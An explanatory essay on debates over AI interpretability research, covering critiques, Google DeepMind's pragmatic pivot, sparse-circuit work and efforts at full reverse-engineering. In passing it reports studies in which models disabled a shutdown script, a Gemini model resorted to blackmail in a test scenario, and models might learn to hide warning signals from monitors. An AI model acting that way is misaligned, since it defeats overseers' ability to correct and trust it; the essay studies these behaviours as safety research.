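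Segerie also thought that simpler methods would usually succeed first. He expected that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, ordinary prompting would have contributed most to the discovery. The incidents of 2026 fit this reasonably well. His own preferred safeguard, reading the reasoning that models write out in English, has held up less well. He hoped to rely on it, and put the chance that it would remain possible in the systems that matter at about 60 per cent. By late 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team was citing the declining value of written reasoning as a reason for its own work.

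Both critiques try to explain why the field attracts so many people. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that it appeals to researchers who like tidy explanations. Segerie noted that 14 of the 16 final projects at one training programme in June 2023 were on interpretability. He had sent students into the field himself and regretted it. These figures may show that too many people were working on interpretability, but they don't show whether the work can succeed.

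### A defender's answers and his concession

Christopher Potts of Stanford, one of the researchers who replied to the later illusion claim, answers several of Hendrycks and Hiscott's points in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), though he does not mention them. To the claim that complex models can't be understood, he replies that these networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. They should therefore be much easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. He allows that current methods may not be the right ones. His reply shows that the attempt is reasonable, but a system can be fully open to inspection and still have no explanation short enough to use.

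His answer about the field's track record is stronger. In 2013, researchers found a state-of-the-art image classifier by using a new method of seeing what a network responds to. More recently, the discovery of the attention heads that continue repeated sequences helped other researchers design better versions of a different type of language model. Given these results, it is wrong to call the returns "roughly nonexistent" if that covers all uses. But both results made models more capable, and Segerie had cited the discovery of these attention heads as one of the field's harms.

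On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics, writing that he doesn't "have a success story to point to". He discusses the 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, which Eric Ho had used to argue for better tools. People noticed the flattery in the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or used one to detect the problem. If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects such tests to become less reliable as the stakes rise and adversaries become more determined.

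### What the sceptics would need to see

Hendrycks had his most public vindication in December 2025, when Nanda announced the DeepMind team's turn to concrete safety problems. Hendrycks thanked him in a comment, adding that "most people pivot quietly", and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He also thought the community should reflect on its reverence for leading figures, and named Olah. Nanda had given up a good deal. The interviewer Robert Wiblin reports Nanda's view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". But Nanda's team kept studying the insides of models and did not claim that full reverse-engineering was useless.

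Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the field's track record should decide how much attention it gets. They don't say what record would be good enough, but their complaints suggest that an interpretation would have to hold on data the researchers did not use to find it, including rare cases, and work on a current model without months of labour for each behaviour. Segerie would want interpretability to reveal something before it showed in a model's behaviour. Potts would be convinced if interpretability played a meaningful part in dealing with a problem like the flattery.

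One result could satisfy all of them. Before a model's release, researchers who study its internals would predict a specific harmful behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. Testers with the same time and budget but no access to the internals would miss it. When somebody then created those conditions, the model would behave as predicted. If the prediction came from a direction for a concept chosen in advance, Hendrycks could fairly count it as a success for representation engineering. To change his mind about mechanisms, the prediction would have to depend on a feature or circuit that nobody had thought to look for.

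## The case for judging interpretability by concrete tasks

When Neel Nanda announced Google DeepMind's change of direction in December 2025, he argued that researchers had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. This differs from Hendrycks's objection that neural networks are the wrong kind of thing to take apart. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 trying to improve SAEs' reconstruction scores. The scores went up, but in the first six months the team learned little about whether SAEs would ever give a readable account of a model. Perfect reconstruction would have settled the question but looked unrealistic, and nobody could say how much a slightly smaller error mattered.

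The team now judges projects by what they allow people to do. Wiblin says that some months earlier, Nanda had described his view of the field as moving from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

Nanda bases his advice on his team's priority, which is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to turn out well. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that will be useful in two to five, because AGI might arrive that soon. Someone who wants to understand networks for their own sake, or who is confident that AGI is decades away, has less reason to take the advice, though Nanda thinks quick feedback helps with almost any long-term goal.

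### From a North Star to a proxy task

A project starts with an account of how the research could help. The researcher uses this to pick a *North Star*, a goal that would bring people closer to being ready for AGI. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk he gave the same week, Nanda says the team starts with the problems that must be solved for AGI to go well, narrows them to those that suit interpretability researchers, and then to those it can study on today's models. A North Star usually concerns models that don't exist yet, so the researcher translates it into a *proxy task* that can be measured on current models.

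Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed these steps in a project that the team supervised. Developers often adjust a trained model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Sometimes every example contains a misleading cue that developers can't remove. If the right answer is always the longest one, for example, the model may learn to prefer long answers. Nanda's more worrying case is a capable model that notices hints that it is in training. The North Star was to control what a model learns in such situations. The proxy task was to fine-tune a model on data in which every example had a misleading cue, and to stop it from learning the cue without changing the data. Several methods failed before Casademunt and Juang succeeded by ablating the parts of the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

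Nanda judges a proxy task by whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress toward the North Star. If it wouldn't, he thinks you need another task. He thinks lowering an SAE's reconstruction error fails this test because he can't see which North Star it would advance.

A task can pass the test and still mislead researchers. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Nanda gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now". It would get full marks on a benchmark made of such confessions but miss a model that deceived people strategically. He advises researchers to look for flaws in their own results, try their methods on different data, and replace a task that has drifted from its goal. This is good advice, but researchers have to notice the drift, and they can't measure it directly because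 the North Star goal is out of reach. Barez and colleagues list the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

One commenter on the post thought the team was looking for its proxies in the wrong place. Nanda prefers problems that arise naturally in real models and is wary of exploring models deliberately trained to misbehave. The commenter replied that future systems will know their own situation and may be scheming, so an artificial model with those traits could be more informative than a natural one without them. His example was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on current models, perhaps only because they don't expect it, and researchers could check by training a model to expect it. Nanda accepted artificial models for narrow questions like this, but doubted that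 exploring them more generally would teach anything that applied to real ones. The two largely agreed in the end. Their exchange shows how much depends on the choice of proxy, and the procedure provides a way to test a proxy but doesn't explain how to find a good one.

### The shutdown study

Once researchers have a task, Nanda wants them to try the simplest methods first, an approach he calls *method minimalism*. They should ask the model, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer), prefill its response, train a probe or add a steering vector, and try more elaborate methods only when these have failed. He thinks interpretability researchers, himself included, are biased towards techniques that are satisfying to invent. More complex methods also have more settings to tune and more places for bugs.

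His main illustration is a study of a model that seemed to resist being switched off. The model worked on a series of maths problems in a command-line terminal, requesting each new one with a command. The researchers told it that if it requested the next problem at a certain point, the machine would shut down before the model had finished the set. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did. Some models did this even when asked to allow the shutdown. A reader could easily take this for a self-preservation instinct.

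The team wanted to know whether apparent misalignment of this sort was real or had an innocent explanation. Methods that look inside the network were expensive to run on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought. The model appeared to be confused because it had been told both to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and sometimes it put the maths first. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini then complied every time, and they ended the investigation.

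The change of prompt supports this explanation, because a clearer instruction should not have been enough to make Gemini comply if it had been determined to stay on. The result is weaker evidence about a model that suspects a test, since such a model might comply for that reason. It also doesn't extend to every model. Nanda notes that Palisade, a research group that also studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even after the clarification. He guesses that they treat the script as a coding puzzle, but he can't check because outsiders have no access to their internals. Looking inside these models might have helped explain behaviour that changing the prompt did not.

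Nanda no longer believes that studying a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. He thinks both can mislead, and he puts more trust in researchers who try to prove themselves wrong and combine several kinds of evidence.

### How much room for curiosity

When a project has no task at the start, Nanda recommends choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, exploring freely for a fixed period (his team aims for two weeks), and then looking for a task that would confirm the findings. A researcher who finds no such task can extend the period once, with a new limit, and should otherwise move on. The confirming evidence has to make sense outside interpretability. Evidence that adding a direction to the activations changes what the model does counts for more than evidence that a feature "represents" some concept.

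Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin worked roughly in this way when they compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders a step. When they gave the ordinary model that first word, it reconsidered fairly competently. They guessed that it already had the skill and only failed to use it at the right times. To test this, they let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to decide when to apply a steering vector that pushed the ordinary model to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

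Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic explores more freely. Lindsey finds tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then, and he is wary of focusing on them. In one project he supervised, Christina Lu and her colleagues began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays, and spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal. They eventually noticed that the direction along which the model's activations varied most seemed to track how far it was playing that character. They had tasks to test only after that, such as whether keeping the activations high along this direction made the model harder to jailbreak. Nanda grants that the project might have failed if it had begun with proxy tasks. He thinks Lindsey's team can work this way because its members have unusually good judgement and are among the first to see inside new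 models, where discoveries are easier to make. That may be so, but the best exploratory group he knows of ignores the two-week limit, and he has no comparison to show that other groups do better with it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, objected to this style of reasoning in a comment on the post. He argued that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that planning for impact steers people away from such discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. It felt to him as if everyone had given up on solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

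Newton and Darwin are examples chosen with hindsight, and nobody has counted the open-ended inquiries that came to nothing. Still, Ngo's argument holds even if most of them fail. If one breakthrough is worth a thousand modest results, a field that drops every unproductive idea after two weeks could lose more than it saves. Nanda says this argument "might be true" and that his own team disagrees about it. He argues that curiosity-driven work is already too common because researchers enjoy it, so the next researcher to join the field should probably do something else. But he admits that he finds it hard to tell whether full reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

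Rohin Shah, who works on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that most progress in the world is incremental, and that many people believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk from AI. Ngo then withdrew some of his wording and distinguished three kinds of work: political persuasion, engineering that makes models safer, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He saw ambitious interpretability as an attempt at the science. Pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering, but he feared it would drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. One sign of the science he wanted is that, if it worked, people would know in advance. Shah thought that methods such as monitoring a model's chain of thought might prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could know beforehand that they would. They disagree partly because Ngo wants research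 that could in principle provide that assurance, while Shah is willing to reduce the risk without it.

David Bau, who runs an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University, made a gentler case in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Around 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, were making spectacles, which improved many people's lives. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and impressed the Venetian senate by showing it distant ships. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, because it is a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart.

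The Galileo story supports Nanda's position more than Bau intends. A reader objected that Galileo had long been working on the great questions of his day, and Bau agreed and revised the passage. Galileo wanted to know whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and he had a quick way to get evidence. Nanda's filters would have ruled out the question itself, since it had no bearing on ships. Bau and Nanda therefore differ mainly in what they want from the field, and Nanda had already said that North Stars matter less to people who want scientific understanding.

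### Why the team gave up on the whole network

Nanda lists five reasons why a near-complete account of a network still looks far off:

- **Superposition.** Networks may mix concepts across several layers as well as within one, so that no one layer contains the whole of a concept.
- **Longer and messier computation.** Models now write long chains of thought, choosing each word partly at random, and they use tools and take part in long exchanges. An account of how a model produces one word covers a tiny part of this.
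- **Approximation error.** The reconstruction error of SAEs and related methods is still large and shows no sign of going away. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, which suggests that the missing part is more than noise.
- **Self-repair.** Other components partly make up for an ablated one, which blurs the result.
- **Cost.** Researchers can train networks that are easier to read from the outset, but nothing suggests that this will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

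The approximation error, self-repair and cost are problems with present techniques, and better techniques might solve them. The complexity of what models do is a harder problem to dismiss, because it increases as the models improve.

Nanda thinks networks contain some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability's successes have come from the legible part. He is content to work with that part and to ignore the rest or limit its effects. He accepts the criticism that this is giving up in a strictly technical sense, since the team has abandoned complete reverse-engineering, but says the team is still pursuing its real aim of making AGI go well. He can't rule out that the ambitious programme would succeed with more time and investment, and he wants it to continue as one bet among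 several.

His most disputed claim is that people should judge this bet like any other, by what it achieves on tasks and not by its approximation error. But some kinds of understanding may be useful only when they are nearly complete. For example, a method might need to explain 95 per cent of a model before it could rule out hidden goals. At 60 or even 80 per cent, it would do worse than a simple probe on every task, and someone judging it strictly by results would stop the work years too early.

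Nanda partly answers this by allowing proxy tasks that test understanding, such as a prediction that would fail if the explanation were wrong. He and his colleagues once claimed that a model's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations. If so, removing the direction should make the model answer such requests, and it did. An ambitious researcher could submit to tests of this kind long before having a complete account, and would not need to beat a simpler method at a practical job. This makes the case for concrete tasks much easier to accept, but it doesn't settle what to do with a programme whose predictions keep coming true but never become useful.

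The blogger yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, expects such a programme to lose its support. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to track both what researchers learn about a model and how far they improve a chosen measure, but he thinks the measure takes over because it is the only kind of progress that everybody can see. In his view, researchers then have to do the extra work of studying internals while competing against methods that don't require it, and projects survive by winning that competition, regardless of what they taught anyone about the model. He would rather people committed either to understanding models or to improving the measure.

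Method minimalism partly answers this complaint, because a researcher who follows it uses internal methods only after simpler ones have failed. His example, Anthropic's natural language autoencoders of May 2026, also fits the complaint poorly. These train a model to describe activations in ordinary words, and Anthropic warned that the descriptions might include things the activations don't contain. That is a serious defect, but the obvious way to expose it is to test the descriptions on a task where they could turn out false. The worry about incentives still stands. Nanda asks for baselines when the contribution is a method and for successful predictions when it is an insight, but he also says that most safety-relevant contributions are methods. Under that rule, most projects will face the harder test, comparison with baselines.

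### What the team did in 2026

The pivot did not end the team's work on SAEs. Less than three weeks after the post, the team announced in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) an open suite of interpretability tools, including SAEs, for the whole Gemma 3 family of models. This is consistent with Nanda's view that SAEs are good at finding things nobody expected but deserve less investment than the field had given them.

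Much of the team's later work hardly looks like interpretability. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026), the team asked which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related behaviour. Developers first train a model to predict text, then show it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then reward it for doing well. The researchers took two Gemini models that had been through only the first stage, added the second, and compared them with the released models, which had been through all three. The results were very similar on measures such as refusing harmless requests and cheating on a programming problem. The researchers had not expected this, and they limit the claim to Gemini. One reader suggested that Google's later safety training might be weak.

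A follow-up by Google DeepMind shows how researchers from the old programme can apply their skills without looking inside the network. Gemini 3 Flash sometimes rejected documents from 2026 as fake, and in a test scenario it sometimes used blackmail. Removing the training examples that seemed responsible made almost no difference. The researchers then kept the questions but swapped the answers, using some written by a Gemini model and some from the training data of Olmo, an open model without these behaviours. Swapping the answers to questions that mentioned dates, between 5 and 10 per cent of the set, was enough to produce or prevent the confusion about dates. Swapping the answers to role-play questions had the same effect on blackmail. The researchers compare this with inserting activations from one run of a model into another, where they learn more from replacing a part than from deleting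 it. They call the results preliminary.

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team still takes the pragmatic approach and measures progress with proxy tasks. The team had helped put probes into Google's production safeguards against misuse, and had supervised outside researchers who investigate suspicious behaviour, as the shutdown study did. Shah and Farquhar also believe that the pivot significantly influenced other researchers, though they are judging their own influence. The team's emphasis had shifted from finding methods to getting them into products. Shah told Wiblin that the work of fitting ideas into a complicated organisation, rather than a lack of ideas, now held his team back.

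Shah and Farquhar describe preparing for models without a readable chain of thought as a key goal of the interpretability work. This newer priority could bring the team back towards deeper methods, because the shutdown study and many of the simple methods that Nanda recommends start with the chain of thought. The team has begun to study DiffusionGemma, a model that doesn't write its text one word after another, to see how much of its reasoning people can still follow.

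### What would change the team's view

The clearest evidence for full reverse-engineering would be that it solved an important task after prompting, probes and steering had failed. Nanda says he would welcome such a result however complex the method was. Complex methods could also become more competitive without any breakthrough if models stopped producing readable reasoning, because simple methods would then work less well. If advanced AI works quite differently from today's language models, the team's proxies will have measured the wrong thing. Nanda accepts that people who expect this should be less enthusiastic about his approach, but he thinks they should feel the same about nearly all experimental safety research.

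It would be evidence against the standard itself if a line of research failed on every concrete task for years and then delivered something that no series of small successes would have reached. Nanda's team is unlikely to produce that evidence, because its own rules would have ended the project before then. It would have to come from researchers who kept going without succeeding on any task.

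## The case for continuing towards full reverse-engineering

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wants to continue the ambitious programme and thinks people have greatly exaggerated its death. He set out his views in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published in the same month as Nanda's post, where he speaks for himself and not for his team.

### Why understand more than the task requires

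Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging software by printing a few values, rerunning the code and guessing what went wrong. Each run gives a little information, and the results together can mislead. A debugger lets the programmer pause the program and inspect everything, which often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would do the same for models, and would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. The shutdown study was such a case, because a confused model and a scheming one that suspected a test might both have complied with the clearer instruction.

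The debugger analogy shows why the goal is worth having, but a debugger is useful because programmers have named the variables. Someone who pauses a neural network sees billions of unnamed numbers, and most of the work is finding out what they stand for.

Gao also argues that understanding is more likely to carry over to future systems, which he expects to look very different from today's. Someone who knows why a fix to a program worked can predict which changes will undo it, but someone who found the fix by switching vaguely relevant settings on and off can't. Gao says that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and that their users are only hoping they last long enough. A sceptic could reply that the details of how a 2025 model counts brackets may go out of date faster than a general method such as probing. Gao's argument therefore depends on different kinds of networks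 sharing some mechanisms.

### How to check an explanation

Nanda's team had found reconstruction scores a poor guide to progress, but Gao thinks better measures exist.

One of them tests explanations of features. Suppose researchers explain a feature as "active on words inside quotation marks". A person or an AI system reads new text and this explanation, without seeing the real activations, and estimates how strongly the feature should activate at each word. The researchers then replace the real activations with these estimates and let the model continue. If its predictions stay as good, the explanation has captured what the model was using. If the feature also grows stronger as a quotation gets longer, and later layers rely on this, the estimates will lack that information and the predictions will get worse. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how easily people find a pattern in the examples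 that activate a feature most, and a mistaken pattern would fail this test.

Researchers already test circuits by ablating them and, separately, by ablating everything outside them. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, is a stricter test. If researchers claim that two values of a component mean the same thing, swapping one for the other must not harm performance. If they claim that a component is irrelevant, giving it any value it takes on ordinary text must not harm performance either.

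The requirement for irrelevant components is stricter than ablation with an average. In an invented example, a circuit sends a signal of 3 to a neuron that responds to any positive total, and a supposedly irrelevant component adds +5 or −5 equally often. The component's average is 0, so after ablation the neuron receives 3 and responds correctly. If researchers instead insert −5 from another text, the neuron receives −2 and does not respond, which shows that the component has an effect that the average hid.

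### What a score of zero means

Gao writes that the strongest measures researchers can think of give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". He takes this as good news because it leaves the field plenty of room to improve. He thinks researchers have to use weaker measures for now and move to stronger ones as they succeed. AI developers have made rapid progress without an agreed definition of AGI, so he doesn't think interpretability needs an agreed definition of full understanding. He thinks the main obstacle is social. A paper that meets a stricter standard may explain no more than an older paper, so nobody wants to write it, and he asks the field to give more credit for rigour.

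A sceptic can take the same zero to mean that years of work have produced no passes. The number fits either reading, because a test that every method fails may be hard or impossible. A measure stuck at zero also can't show whether one method is better than another, so in practice researchers rely on the weaker measures. The programme therefore depends on whether progress on the weaker measures leads to progress on the stricter ones. Gao's own best result allows a first check.

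### Smaller circuits in a new kind of model

Gao uses a 2022 study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, as the baseline for measuring progress. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model correctly continues with "Mary". The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head has 64 channels, the separate numbers through which it selects and moves information, so the circuit includes more than 1,500 channels. The circuit leaves out the model's MLPs, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers.

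In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead trained new models to be easier to read from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with very few connections can't easily spread a concept across many places, so this training favours keeping concepts separate.

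The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that gave the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent (a loss of 0.15), with every other component frozen at its average over the training text. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

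The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second attention head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. The same brackets give a lower average in a longer text, so the researchers predicted that the model would get long nested lists wrong. It did, even with all its components in place. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused errors. Dense models of similar ability failed on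 long lists too.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper. Nanda asks for predictions that would fail if the explanation were wrong, and this one came true on unusual inputs, where the explanation of Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads had not held up. The failure in dense models also gives some support to Gao's hope that different networks share mechanisms, though the evidence covers only one behaviour in small models.

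Gao's test of a circuit is stricter than the one used in 2022. The 2022 researchers replaced the components outside their circuit with averages over sentences like the ones they were studying. Such averages keep whatever those sentences have in common, for instance that a name should come next, so the rest of the model could still help the circuit. Gao averages over all the training text, which removes that help. But the comparison also favours his method unfairly, because the 2022 study explained a model that already existed, while his explained models built to be explained. Gao concedes that this makes the two harder to compare, and guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models.

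### What the sparse models cost and leave out

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and run little faster when most of the numbers are zero. Gao and colleagues think better engineering could narrow the gap but never close it, so they don't expect sparse models to match the leading systems. They also found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

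The researchers examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. In more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread across components that also did other things.

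The circuits also don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. The paper's version of the swapping test replaced each component's range of values with two, a low one and a high one. Some circuits passed, but many did not. One reason is harmless. A component in the bracket circuit has three meaningful values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list, so two values can't represent it fully. A worse sign is that removing more weights improved the easier measure, circuit size, while models with more weights generally did better on the stricter two-value test, though the results were noisy.

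To study an existing model, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both used models with four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary. They suggest using the method to build a series of readable models, up to the level of GPT-3, to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger ones. They also suggest using it to make a sparse copy of a leading model's behaviour in one important area, such as deception.

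### Reading a network one weight at a time

Gao admits that neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how much harder. They sampled non-zero weights from the MLPs of two sparse and two dense models, set them to zero one at a time, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. An AI system then wrote up to 100 candidate rules per weight for when it matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words such as "called" and "shouted".

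To test a rule, they switched the weight on only where the rule applied. To pass, this had to recover at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect on performance, and switching the weight on everywhere else could recover at most 25 per cent. A rule also failed if it covered more than half of the text. The test resembles Gao's simulated activations, since the written rule determines what the model receives.

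The best rule held up reliably on new text for 15 per cent of the weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 10 per cent in the other sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in the dense models. The paper's summary gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent, but the figures here come from a stricter test. Even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter in the sparse models passed. The rules describe when a weight matters, but not what it does then. Sparse training therefore helps a great deal, but most of the weights that remain in these small models still have no short explanation.

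### Splitting up the weights of existing models

*Parameter decomposition* tries to avoid retraining by splitting an existing model's weights into a sum of simple pieces, chosen so that only a few matter for any one input. For example, a weight matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) maps the input (1, 1) to (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) to (2, −2), using all four weights each time. But the matrix is also the sum of one piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and another with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first piece alone produces the output for (1, 1), and the second alone produces the output for (1, −1), because the other piece contributes zero in each case.

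In this example the split makes the block easier to describe without changing what it computes. In a real network researchers have to find the pieces through further training, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim warn that the result may reflect the objective of that training rather than the model's own computation. Gao calls the approach promising. In July 2026 Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim still described such readable pieces as yet to be found in dense models, and hoped to apply their method to leading models once they were.

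### Tiny models that nobody can explain

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 weights, to test the ambitious programme on a small scale. It did so with the debate between Nanda and Gao in mind. The Center's researchers think ambitious work has put too much effort into partly understanding huge models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

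They define explaining a model, unusually, as estimating how well it performs by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. They judge an estimate by whether it is as accurate as random testing that uses the same computing power. To judge full understanding, they measure how much surprise an explanation leaves, counting one bit for each fact that had an even chance of being otherwise. An explanation is complete when it leaves no more bits of surprise than training needed to select the model.

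The models the researchers studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest they describe has 10 weights and handles lists of two. Its output follows one of six simple formulas, depending on the input. Four of them always give the right answer, and the other two compare the numbers using weights that are equal to within 1 part in 2,048. From this the researchers calculated that the model should fail on about one list in 13,000, and it does. The explanation requires about 40 bits, 22 of them for the two near-equalities, and the researchers think training plausibly did about that much selection.

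The Center's researchers believe they more or less understand a model with 32 weights, which handles lists of three numbers. They could not fully explain the next one they worked on seriously, which has 432 weights and handles lists of ten. They learned that several of its 16 neurons track the largest number so far, or the largest with one item left out. They used this idea to build a model by hand that was right 99 per cent of the time, against 95.3 per cent for the trained model. But most of the other neurons had denser connections, and the researchers could not use what they knew to estimate the trained model's accuracy. Readers who tried the problem have since described more of the neurons, though one of them said his account was far from complete by the Center's standard.

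Random testing is hard to beat here, because 10,000 random lists are enough to measure the model's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points almost instantly. A sceptic could say that this makes the standard unreasonable, since a biologist can understand a heart without predicting its failure rate. But language models easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so a full account of a language model would have to include mechanisms like these. Researchers can't yet explain a model with 432 weights, so they are a long way from explaining one with billions.

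The Center has since made progress of another kind. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method summarises the possible inputs statistically (their averages, how their values vary together, and how far they depart from a bell curve) and calculates how each layer changes the summary. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat random testing over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, which matters for safety because testers need about a million tries to see a one-in-a-million failure once. However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, so they lacked the learned structure that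 makes the 432-weight model difficult.

### Can anyone understand a whole model?

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked what Gao meant by full understanding, and argued that each possible answer fails. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, it is unattainable, because models absorb much of the world's detail and, as Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued, no person can hold it all. It is still unattainable if the person can take a long time over each question, because a perfect answer has to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in the model that would change it. The commenter had once been more hopeful about accepting good approximate arguments, but now considered them unreliable in practice, because networks compensate for damage and contain attention heads that push against the right answer. This more modest goal also sounded to the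 commenter like pragmatic interpretability.

The argument about hidden structure is the most serious because it applies even to narrow questions. Even if a circuit explains how a model closes strings, something else in the network could interfere on an unusual input. Causal scrubbing reduces this risk by giving the rest of the network many different values, but those values can only come from the text researchers have.

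The Alignment Research Center avoids the objection by dropping the requirement that a person understand the model. If a procedure could calculate from the weights how often a model does something dangerous, nobody would need to hold the details in mind. The Center accepts that this makes its work ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps not "interpretability". Such a procedure would provide assurance, but not the insight that Gao wants from a debugger.

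Another reader defended the ambitious programme partly because they expected the usefulness of pragmatic methods to plateau. Those methods usually find a warning signal and then push against it, which encourages models to hide the signal. Understanding the cause of a problem would let developers correct the cause itself, and might be harder for a model to evade. The reader considered a research direction promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and a lot of AI labour, even if it looks very limited now.

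The commenter who raised the objection liked most of the ambitious research, thought it more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems, and wanted it to continue. The two sides therefore disagree more about what researchers should promise than about the work itself.

### Milestones

Gao's main milestone is an "interpretable GPT-1", a fully readable counterpart to OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. He thinks researchers could build one by designing good measures and then working to improve their scores, and that doing so would teach them how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He doesn't define the milestone exactly, but his own tests suggest that researchers would reach it when they had written explanations for all of the model's components and the model still predicted ordinary text about as well after they replaced every component's activations at once with simulated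 ones.

Explaining all of a model's components at once is much harder than explaining them one by one, because small errors accumulate. If replacing each of 1,000 components with its explanation reduced performance by 0.1 per cent and the losses multiplied, only about 37 per cent of the original performance would be left.

Smaller results would also support the programme. One would be a method that scores above zero on full causal scrubbing for a language model, even a small one. Another would be an explanation of the 432-weight model good enough to match random testing. A third would be a sparse copy of part of an existing commercial model that predicts a failure testers then confirm, as the bracket circuit did in the small models.

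If the share of weights with a working explanation fell as sparse models grew, that would count against the programme, because each larger model would be further from the goal of an interpretable GPT-1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a bleaker possibility, that more capable models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Repeated failure on larger models would suggest this but not prove it, because someone could still find a better method. Gao sets no date for the interpretable GPT-1, so not having one by a particular year would not show that he was wrong.

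## Do the features and circuits found describe the model?

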